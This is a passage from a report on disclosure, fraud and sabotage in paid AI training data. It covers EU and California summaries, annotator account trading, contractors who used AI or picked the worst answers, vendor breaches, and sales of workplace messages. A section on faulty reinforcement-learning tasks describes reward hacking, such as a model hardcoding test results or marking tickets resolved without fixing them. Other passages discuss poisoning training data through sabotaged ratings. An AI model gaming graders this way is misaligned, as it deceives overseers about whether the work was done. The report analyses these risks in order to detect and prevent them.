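Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the summary requirement. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one.

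The tracker uses a method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed, with 242 checks. It grades each summary for transparency, meaning that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and for usefulness, meaning that people can find the summary and understand it well enough to act on it. Pleias, a small French developer of open models, got an A+ for both. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+.

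A high grade doesn't necessarily mean a developer has revealed much about paid data. The checks follow the form, so 46 concern scraped data and only 27 concern private data from third parties. Bria AI, which markets its image generators as trained on licensed pictures, scored B+ and A+. This suggests that a business built on licensing can describe its data well, but Bria also had less to disclose than a company that scrapes the web. The graders work from the documents and can't open a private dataset to check whether the description is accurate.

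Readers may learn little from a summary, as GPT-6 Astra's shows. The question about commercial licences has two answers, "yes" and "no", but OpenAI added a third, "other", and ticked it. It explained that its partnerships may include the right to show partners' content in its products, access to private archives, or both. It also ticked text, images, video and audio, so some licensed material of each kind may have gone into the model, but the answer doesn't confirm this. Asked about the nature and languages of the content in other private datasets, OpenAI wrote that the data span "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

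OpenAI's answer about scraped data is also vague. It describes categories such as patent repositories, legal resources and community sites, but doesn't list domains. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, as of August, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Developers have therefore disclosed little more about scraped data than about licensed data, although the form calls for far more detail about scraped data.

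Many summaries name Common Crawl, which anyone can search. Most don't specify which edition the developer used, so a researcher would have to check several. A licensed archive, by contrast, has no public copy to check.

### California's question about purchases

Since January 1, 2026, California's law AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, their sources or owners, how many data points they contain, and when the developer collected them. Unlike the European form, the law has no lighter rule for licensed data. But it requires only a "high-level summary", and developers have taken advantage of that.

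OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It mentions "data that we partner with third parties to access" but doesn't state whether OpenAI bought or licensed any of it. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says directly that the company used licensed datasets and others that it commissioned.

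Anthropic's statement is longer. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes it as describing data from third-party providers "through commercial arrangements", which at least implies payment. But it gives the size as "billions of tokens". Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Anthropic's figure is probably either too low by a factor of thousands or too vague to be informative. Johnston also argues that the statement has no obvious place for the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, though he allows that they could count as third-party data if an outside firm did the scanning.

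According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), many developers seem to have been waiting for the large companies to publish these statements and will probably follow their approach. It is uncertain whether developers who violate AB 2013 would be punished. Davis+Gilbert, another law firm, notes that the act sets no penalty of its own, though Popular AI reports that the state could enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

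The AI developer xAI has sued to block AB 2013. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and unconstitutionally takes its property by making it reveal trade secrets. It says even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, like other disclosures consumers rely on, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

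On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so developers still have to comply. Even if the state wins, developers might not disclose much more detail. California has defended AB 2013 partly by stressing that it requires only high-level descriptions, so it could be awkward for the state to demand the names of sellers later.

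### Whether disclosure is improving

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators about how companies acquire data, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which could have lowered the average. The lower average is therefore good evidence that disclosure was poor at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence of how much it had declined.

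Those scores also came before California's first deadline and before enforcement began in Europe, so they can't show whether either law works. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 European summaries by August and listed 80 in December. In August it knew of only one Chinese developer that had published any, but the December list also includes summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The largest developers' grades remain mediocre. The laws seem to have persuaded more companies to publish something, but not yet to disclose much about the data they bought.

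In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) compare these rules to nutrition labels for food and argue that lawmakers have given too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Nutrition labels help because shoppers can compare products on the same measure, but readers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements can't tell which company relies more on paid data.

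### Who can inspect purchased data

Regulators, parties to a lawsuit and sellers may be able to inspect a dataset that the public can't.

| Audience | What it can inspect | Main limit for paid data |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Published summaries, announced deals and open datasets | Summaries rarely name sellers |
| Regulators | In the EU, the summary and the technical records behind it | The AI Office does not check individual works |
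| Courts | Contracts, internal messages and data relevant to a lawsuit | Someone has to sue, and much of the evidence may stay confidential |
| The data seller | Its own delivery records, plus whatever its contract lets it see | It may not know what the developer did with the data |

Members of the public can't learn much more by asking developers. Researchers at two universities in California used the state's privacy law to request the personal data that OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others held about them. According to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, none of the replies addressed the request for training data. Voluntary European Commission guidance recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website, but it doesn't cover licensed archives.

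Regulators have more power. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, order corrections, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also requires most developers to keep technical records of where their training data came from and to give these records to the AI Office on request, so the Office could learn the names of sellers that the public never sees. However, the Commission states that the AI Office will not check the data work by work to see whether a model used a particular item. An official might therefore confirm that a developer licensed a magazine's archive without noticing that a chatbot wrote part of the archive.

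Courts have produced the most detailed information so far. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's books came from the authors' lawsuit. Johnston points out that Anthropic's California statement doesn't mention the pirate libraries. Legal evidence is unusually good because each side can demand documents, question witnesses under oath, and has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

Payment makes copyright lawsuits less likely, because a publisher has little reason to sue over a use it was paid for. The evidence from these lawsuits will therefore mostly concern data that developers took without a licence. Disputes about faulty or faked paid data would be between buyer and seller, who may have agreed to settle them privately.

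The seller knows exactly what it delivered and can compare that with later claims about the data. If its contract includes an audit right, it may also see how the developer stored and used the data. But a seller is poorly suited to checking the data's integrity, because it has reasons not to report problems. A forum whose archive contains thousands of fake posts has more to lose than anyone from their discovery, and it might not want to upset a customer whose licence is about to expire.

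### Reasons for secrecy, and confidential audits

Developers and regulators most often cite trade secrecy as the reason not to disclose paid data. A list of suppliers can reveal which skills a company is trying to improve. This is a serious objection to publishing every purchase immediately, but it is weaker for older models and for deals that the seller has already announced. A delay of a year or two might protect most of the commercial advantage.

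Privacy justifies hiding the contents of some datasets, but not the identity of every seller. Publishing patients' records would be indefensible even with the names removed, since someone might still recognise the patients. Naming Tempus as the source of the records would not expose any patient. Small datasets are a harder case, because naming a specialised supplier could identify the few people who worked for it.

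Keeping suppliers' names secret might also hinder attackers. Carlini and colleagues found their expired domains in published lists of image addresses, and a saboteur could use a list of suppliers to choose which annotation firm to join. But secrecy gives only partial protection, because the largest forum deals are already public and a determined attacker can guess at others. It also stops independent researchers from warning a developer that one of its suppliers has a problem.

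Some opponents of disclosure argue that a complete list is impossible. California's proposed AB 412 would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they train on, and OpenAI urged legislators in December 2025 not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in a training set. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out in an article on Techdirt's *ai training* page that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to check against, and that copyright information on the open web is often missing or unverifiable. This argument is strong for scraped pages but hardly applies to the names of sellers, since a developer can't pay a company without knowing who it is. Listing every work in a licensed archive would be harder than naming the seller, but still easier than listing works from the web if the seller supplied a catalogue.

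Giving auditors confidential access could meet many of the objections to publication. An independent auditor could read the contracts, compare the sellers' delivery records with the training logs, test samples of the data and publish only the conclusions. Lawyers already examine sensitive evidence under similar restrictions. Data contracts often forbid the parties to reveal their terms, so developers and sellers would need to add an exception for auditors, or a law would have to override those clauses.

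If only an auditor can see the paid data, the public has to trust that auditor. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient firm or limit what the firm sees, so a regulator should probably choose the auditor or at least set the scope of the audit. The auditor also needs to know that the files it is shown are the ones the developer used, which may require the developer to have made a cryptographic record of them before training. Because random samples can miss poisoned articles, the auditor should have the right to ask the seller to identify who supplied a suspicious article.

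## Reported fraud and sabotage in paid annotation

An annotation vendor can usually tell an auditor which account submitted a piece of work, but the account's owner may not have done it. Journalists have learned about this and other kinds of fraud from leaked files and from annotators. They have good evidence of how the fraud is done, but poor evidence of how common it is. Outsiders can't see the data that vendors deliver, so reporters have rarely been able to connect a fraud to a fault in a finished model.

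### Spam in expert work for Google

The best-documented case concerns Scale AI, an annotation company that recruits workers through its platforms Remotasks and Outlier. In 2025, *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents about Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme, in which specialists were supposed to produce training data for Google. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors submitted large amounts of spam to the programme between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot.

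Scale's clients often asked for people with particular degrees, but a former manager who oversaw the review of contributors' work told *Inc.* that nobody verified these degrees or did background checks. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. Reviewers couldn't catch them all, so many got paid. Some of those whom Scale banned came back by using a VPN to hide their location.

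Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards caught spam and removed it before customers received any data. Both accounts could be partly true, since spam can flood a project without reaching the customer. But the former manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down, so some spam probably got through, though only a check of the delivered data could show how much. Landymore speculates that the spam may help explain errors in Google's AI-written search summaries, but has no evidence of a link.

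### The trade in annotator accounts

Outlier pays people according to the usual wages in their country, so an American or European account is worth more than an Indian one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how workers in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines get hold of these accounts. Some buy one, while others do the work as "taskers" for the account's owner and split the wages. One Kenyan tasker told the reporters that a Canadian owner gave him 50%, and he called the reporters' own offer of 40% "not bad". On an account paying $35 an hour, a 40% share would give the tasker $14 and the owner $21.

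A reporter posed as a Spanish resident to learn how people create such accounts. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the reporter's address and phone number and began to register with Outlier. He used a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home and is harder to detect than a VPN. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. A real accomplice would have uploaded a genuine Spanish identity card, and the check would have confirmed that the account's owner existed but not who would do the work.

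The name and country on the record can therefore be genuine when the account opens and false for every task afterwards. A developer that pays for Spanish ratings to learn what people in Spain prefer may get the preferences of someone in Nairobi. If it traces a bad rating to the account, it finds an owner who never saw the task. Account trading always damages provenance, but it only sometimes lowers the quality of the work. Several of the taskers said they were experienced in mathematics or science, and a proof they submit under someone else's name can still be correct.

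Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, of which about 40 have been removed for breaking the site's rules. The number of groups doesn't show how many annotators use a traded account, and the sellers' figures are even less reliable. The man who tried to register the reporter claimed to prepare ten accounts for work every day, and another organiser said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. If the second claim is true, Outlier's checks catch some of this trade, and one person can control many accounts. The taskers wanted wages rather than influence over a model, but a saboteur could buy accounts in the same market.

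Buyers of accounts also get cheated. The reporters paid $70 for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. The seller then demanded another $30, which they paid, and then another $50, but never handed over the password. A working account would earn back the original $70 in two hours, so the threat of a ban would deter hardly anyone. Fraud by sellers slightly helps annotation companies because it makes a banned account harder to replace.

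The companies' own policies drive some of the trade in accounts. Internal memos at Scale called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, and Remotasks closed its Kenyan business in March 2024. AlgorithmWatch suggests the closure may explain why so many taskers are Kenyan. Such a ban completely shuts out only honest applicants, because dishonest ones can rent an account. A tasker who does so loses half the pay and can hardly complain to the platform if the account's owner keeps the rest. Equal pay for equal work would remove one motive for buying a foreign account, but it would cost the companies more and wouldn't help people in banned countries.

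AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. An American student who works for Outlier said the company had begun banning far more people.

### Contractors who use AI or choose the worst answer

Many of the people who rate ChatGPT's answers work for OpenAI through other companies. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors and that several were fired for using AI to do the work. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that "in a group of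 thousands there are tons that have been caught".

That remark doesn't give a rate of cheating. A full count of dismissals wouldn't either, because dismissals would rise if reviewers became more vigilant, even if cheating didn't increase. Measured rates of AI use in online surveys range from almost no participants to most of them, which is too wide a range to estimate the rate among OpenAI's contractors.

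According to an internal document, reviewers on the OpenAI projects must not use AI detectors, because the detectors "are not reliable". Reviewers also must not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. They look for repetitive wording, chatbot-like punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. Scale had earlier advised supervisors on the Google project to use a detector called ZeroGPT. Dropping detectors avoids their false alarms, but people can misjudge writing style too. The OpenAI reviewers are also told not to explain their suspicions, because that would help cheats hide, but this also makes it hard for honest workers to answer an accusation.

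Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. It did not say in its statement what happens to the work that person has already submitted, which may stay in the dataset as human writing.

A different contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, admitted to sabotaging ratings by choosing between answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too. That is probably right for ratings in general, where a saboteur has to outweigh the honest raters. But someone who lied only about one rare subject would have fewer honest raters to outweigh and would be harder to notice.

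The confession is anonymous, and nobody has checked it against the person's ratings. But others may have a similar motive. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Just over half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Such beliefs may cause resentment, which is not evidence of sabotage but is a reason to doubt that wages alone make annotators want the model to succeed.

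### What gets lost between the worker and the developer

AI developers often buy annotation through a chain of companies. *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* follows Katya, an unemployed writer who joined hundreds of others writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria. Her managers called the buyer only "the client". A Chinese version of the article, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), adds that Katya found the work through an advertisement from a recruiter, Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor. Other workers further along the chain reviewed what her group wrote.

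The table shows what each party can know and what it might never pass on to the next party unless a contract requires it.

| Party | What it can know | What may get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Who did the task, and with what help | Use of a chatbot, or doubts about the answer |
| Account owner, if someone else does the work | That a tasker exists, and how to reach them | The tasker's name, country and qualifications |
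| Recruiter or subcontractor | How it found and screened people | Which checks it skipped |
| Vendor | Accounts, payments, edits and reviewers' decisions | Who produced each item, and which items reviewers disputed |
| Laboratory | The vendor, the delivered files and their use in training | Nearly all of this, for the public |

A worker also can't warn a client about a bad project without knowing who the client is. Barber and Denain found that sellers of training tasks often don't know how laboratories use them. These sellers may therefore not realise which faults matter most.

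A vendor's list of experts doesn't show who did a particular task. Casilli, in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, cites a year-long investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that annotation companies had recruited thousands of highly qualified people as "AI tutors" and then left them idle. A buyer would need to know the qualifications of the person who worked on each item, not just totals for the whole workforce.

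Short projects make these records more fragmented. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote in Longreads (2026) that she was "hired and fired on seven different projects over four different platforms" between February and April 2026. Unless platforms share records, a worker's reputation, good or bad, doesn't carry over from one to the next. Insecure work also weakens the main penalty for cheating, because losing an account matters less to someone who expects the project to end soon.

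Honest workers can produce bad data too. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 people, whose median pay was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been trained enough to do. More than half of those with a target time for each task thought it was often too short for accurate work. The survey's organisers campaign for better conditions and their sample may not be representative, but these complaints suggest that a buyer should check a vendor's deadlines as well as its fraud controls.

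### Training tasks that reward the wrong thing

Developers also buy finished tasks for reinforcement learning. If the grader that scores a model's attempts is faulty, a task can do harm even when everyone involved is honest. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a software bug may find the solution in a later version of the project that the task's designer forgot to remove.

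The difficult tasks that developers want are especially vulnerable to cheating. Suppose a model honestly solves a task in 2 of 100 attempts and cheats successfully in another 2. Training then reinforces those four attempts, half of which are cheats. If cheating is easier to learn than solving the task, it will probably become more common with further training.

A training task from a known seller can have good provenance and still teach a model the wrong behaviour. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes several ways this can happen. A coding model can learn to write the expected test results directly into a program instead of fixing it. A customer-service model rewarded for closing tickets can learn to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. In another example, a simulated sales database returns out-of-date information, so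 the model is penalised for sensible decisions and learns to avoid the correct procedure. These are a practitioner's illustrations rather than documented failures of named products.

Buyers complain about faulty tasks. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers use AI to build buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Paying sellers by volume can encourage this. @SkyeSharkie, a pseudonymous former employee of an unnamed vendor, wrote that managers greatly discouraged staff from marking a simulated program as broken because doing so reduced output, so staff designed tasks around the parts that still worked. This is one unverified post, and the writer had recently lost the job, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

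Buyers can catch some faulty tasks before training with a blind solve, in which another annotator tries the task without having seen the answer. If a model passes 2% of the time and no qualified person can solve the task, the model may be exploiting the grader. Someone also has to read the model's successful attempts, because a task that people can solve honestly may still allow cheating.

### Break-ins at vendors

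Someone who breaks into a vendor's systems could copy or alter many workers' data at once. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The infected versions were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them. Mercor was among the companies affected. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and it published samples (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

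The samples suggest that someone copied data, but the amount is disputed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the four-terabyte figure as fact and says the data included source code, a user database, recorded interviews and identity documents. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor had not confirmed the figure.

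None of these three reports mentions altered training data. An extortion gang can make money by copying files and has little reason to change them. But stolen access keys sometimes let an intruder edit files as well as read them, and an intruder who wanted to poison a model would try to avoid notice. Mercor had hired outside investigators, who were still working in early April. A vendor can check for later changes if it records a digital fingerprint of each item when a worker submits it and stores the fingerprints where an intruder can't reach them.

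Copying can also make later poisoning easier. The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers select and label data. The security company Halborn (2026) warns that attackers could use this knowledge to poison OpenAI's data more effectively. That is speculation, but a saboteur who knew what reviewers look for would be more likely to get past them.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, so a vendor can lose a major customer over poor security. But Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that by July Mercor was in talks with investors to double its valuation.

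*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider found 85 Scale AI project documents that anyone with the link could open, and that people could edit some of them. The documents included instructions to annotators, and spreadsheets that labelled named contractors as "cheating" or "mistakenly banned". Editable instructions would be a serious weakness, because changing one sentence could alter the ratings of everyone who followed it. Ticong does not report that anyone made such a change. Scale said it had disabled public sharing and was investigating.

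### How vendors check their workers

Vendors check identities when people sign up, but this does not stop people from trading accounts afterwards. Asking for a live photograph before each session would make it harder to hand an account to someone else, but the owner could still pose for the photograph and then let another person control the computer.

Screen monitoring gives better evidence of how someone did the work. Katya had to pass a background check and install monitoring software before she could start at Mercor. Such software might record a chatbot window or a long pasted answer, but it would miss a chatbot on the worker's phone.

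Monitoring also leaves vendors holding sensitive information. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists at least seven class actions over a data breach at Mercor that exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Stolen identity documents could help someone open false accounts. Vendors can reduce the risk by deleting recordings quickly, but auditors will have less evidence if they later question an item.

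Duplicate labelling gives the same item to several people. Suppose three raters each label an item correctly 80% of the time and the vendor accepts the majority label. The majority is right about 90% of the time. If one rater always chooses the wrong label, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which is 64% of the time. Anyone who controls two of the three accounts decides every result. Using three raters also triples the cost, and raters who secretly use the same chatbot will agree even when it is wrong.

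Vendors can also mix in hidden test items whose answers they already know. If a worker has to get at least eight of ten yes-or-no test items right, someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, and an honest, careful worker who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. But someone who copies a chatbot that is right 95% of the time passes 99% of the time, so honest workers would fail this test more often than chatbot users. The test is even less useful against a saboteur who answers ordinary questions correctly and lies about only one subject, unless the vendor happens to test that subject.

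## Reported manipulation and hidden origins in paid content

Annotation companies commission the work they sell, so they can at least set rules for how people do it. Image libraries, forums and data brokers mostly sell material that people made for other reasons, often before anyone thought of training AI on it. These sellers may have every right to sell an archive but know little about how its contents were made.

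### AI images in a licensed picture library

When Adobe released its image generator Firefly in 2023, it said it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images. It called Firefly a "commercially safe" alternative to rivals such as Midjourney, which were trained on images scraped from the internet. But some of Firefly's training images were generated by those rivals' models, and Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reports that Adobe never made this clear in its many presentations and posts about the training data. Part of the evidence came from statements in Adobe's own Discord group, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*.

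AI-generated images entered Firefly's training data through Adobe's normal process for selling stock pictures. Contributors uploaded pictures they had made with AI, and Adobe trained on them along with the rest. Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that Adobe put the share of AI images at 5%. Adobe also paid bonuses to contributors whose pictures it used for training, including those who had submitted AI images. If Firefly was trained on 200 million images, 5% would be 10 million images from other AI systems.

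Adobe had a record of which pictures were AI-made because contributors had to label them. According to MarketBeat (2024), contributors didn't have to name the generator, so Adobe could have removed all the AI images but couldn't easily have removed only Midjourney's. Some files may have contained more information about their origin than the label did, since Creative Bloq quotes a social media post claiming that many AI images in Adobe Stock still carried artists' names from the prompts. Some of those artists were suing AI companies at the time.

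Adobe replied that it rigorously moderates every image submitted to its library, and Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training* reports that the company still considered the AI images safe to use. Moderators can spot a logo or a famous cartoon character, but they can't tell from a finished picture whose work the rival generator learned from. The licence covers the contributor's picture but not the scraped pictures used to train that generator.

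Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor who works on copyright and advertising law, thought the AI images in Firefly's training data probably didn't make it less commercially safe. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), she added that Adobe didn't have to disclose its training data as long as it wasn't misleading consumers, but that the images undermined the idea that Firefly was different from its competitors. Her assessment seems right. Adobe's staff had argued about the images from early on, so the company knew about them. The worst failure was in auditability, because customers took "licensed" to mean "made by people" and had no way to find out that this was partly false.

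### Stack Overflow users who damaged their own answers

In May 2024, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. The volunteers who wrote the answers got no share of the money. Some of them deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages. The site's moderators restored the text and suspended some of the protesters, including a game designer who said he got a seven-day ban for changing his most popular answers. Stack Overflow argued that contributors had permanently licensed their posts when they published them, and that removing good answers hurt everyone who used the site.

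No public evidence shows that any of the damaged text reached a model. Stack Overflow keeps old versions of each post, so moderators could easily undo the changes, and a buyer who receives the edit history can do the same. A developer that took a single copy before the changes were undone might have collected some protest messages, but these would probably have done little harm because older copies of the same answers were already widespread on the web.

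The protesters wanted people to notice, but someone who wanted to damage a model could have changed one line of a popular answer to introduce a security flaw. Other programmers might have caught it, but such sabotage is harder to screen for than spam because the saboteur may have an old account and an excellent reputation. Selling the archive gave some of the site's most trusted contributors a grievance. Paying them might have helped, although some cared more about consent or credit than money.

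### Fake songs and fake listeners

Music streaming has had much longer than AI licensing to attract organised fraud. Many streaming services set aside a pool of money for royalties and divide it according to how often people play each song. Suppose a pool of $1 million covers 250 million plays. If a fraudster adds 10 million fake plays, the pool is split across 260 million and the fraudster collects about $38,000. The service still pays out $1 million, so the whole loss falls on the other musicians and the service has less reason to look for fraud.

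In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with obtaining hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, having automated accounts play them billions of times, and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. He once calculated that 1,040 accounts playing about 636 songs a day each, at half a cent a play, would earn him about $3,300 a day. He needed many songs so that each would get only a few thousand plays, because a billion plays of one unknown song would have looked suspicious. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit about $8 million.

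Machine-made music has since become far more common. The French streaming service Deezer said in January 2026 that it was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly 39% of all new uploads. It judged that up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent, although the tracks made up only a small share of total listening. The figures depend on Deezer's own detection tool, which it also licenses to other companies, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious.

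Most training data deals work differently from music streaming. A developer that buys an archive spends its own money, so it has a stronger reason than a streaming service to look for fakes. It also gains nothing from duplicate articles and will usually delete them, whereas a song can earn money every time an account plays it. Streaming is a closer analogy for shared royalty pools that pay for each item, and for deals that pay each time an AI system fetches an article.

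### Selling other people's messages

AI developers increasingly want records of how people do office work. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报, gives the example of a support ticket from an employee who can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, a workplace chat service, then someone emails the solution and the repair is saved in a code archive. An AI agent could learn from these combined records how to handle the problem from start to finish.

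Data brokers have started asking companies to sell internal records such as emails, documents, Slack messages and tickets. In November 2026, WIRED described pitches that offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). These are advertised prices, and sellers may get much less. One founder who closed his crypto startup got about $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its workplace data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The broker in that sale, SimpleClosure, had handled more than 150 deals on a platform it opened in April. Some companies refuse to sell. The founder of Warmly, an AI startup that was about to be taken over, turned down Mercor's offer of up to $300,000 for the startup's internal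 records, as well as several similar offers.

Old workplace messages have an advantage over paid annotation because an employee who wrote an email in 2015, for example, had no reason to fake it for an AI company. Santy and colleagues argue that good data are "natural", meaning that people produced them during ordinary activities and not for a data collector. This advantage will weaken as companies learn that their messages can be sold. A startup that expects to fail could have chatbots fill its Slack channels with plausible conversations before the sale. That is speculation, but a buyer who pays for "variety and depth" should probably value messages from before this market existed more than recent ones.

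Consent is the larger problem, because a founder can agree to sell a company's archive even though it contains the words of employees, customers and suppliers. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026) reports that workers often don't know about these sales.

The best-documented case is Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that shut down in May 2026. Bomey (2026) reports in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* that Google won a bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal records in August. The records included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Google paid $10 million, or less than two cents a message, so tracking down each writer to ask for permission would have cost far more than the message was worth.

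The original contract protected most customer data, but not staff records such as time cards, travel records and tax forms, according to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) note in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that some of the employee data went back to 1986. They are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that supported the flight attendants' union in court. They warn that such sales encourage employers to collect as much worker data as possible, and that most US privacy laws exclude workers.

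The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* points out that the contract let Google choose the company that would remove identifying details. That company also had to preserve "referential integrity", meaning the links between records. For example, it might replace "Maria Lopez" with "Employee 4471" everywhere she appears. A developer could then follow a problem from a chat to an email, and could remove everything Employee 4471 wrote if some of it turned out to be false. But the same links that improve provenance also reduce workers' privacy by making them easier to identify. A colleague who remembers that Lopez dealt with a particular cancelled flight could find her message about it, then search for "Employee 4471" to find all her others.

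After protests from the union and 121 members of Congress, Google accepted stricter terms. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that the sale now excludes medical data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. Google also promised not to try to identify anyone, and an independent assessor chosen jointly with the union must review the data after identifying details are removed. The union dropped its objection, and a judge approved the sale on November 17.

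The assessor is a rare example of an outsider who can inspect data that an AI developer bought. However, the review covers privacy, so it won't establish whether the records are accurate. The union's agreement also doesn't mean that each worker consented. Still, Spirit's employees had a union, a judge and national press coverage, which the employees of a small startup that sells its Slack archive privately usually lack.

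### Paying people to record their calls

The app Neon buys conversations from individuals instead of from companies. According to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025), it launched in September 2025 and promised users hundreds or even thousands of dollars a year for recordings of their phone calls, which it would sell to AI companies. Eight days later, it was the second most popular free app in Apple's App Store.

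Journalists at TechCrunch then found they could get other users' recordings, transcripts and phone numbers from Neon's servers, and the company took the app offline. TechRadar's *This viral app paid users to sell their private phone calls* adds that some of the longer calls seemed to be real-world conversations, recorded secretly to earn money through the app. If so, the people recorded hadn't agreed to it, and a buyer who paid for telephone calls would have received something else.

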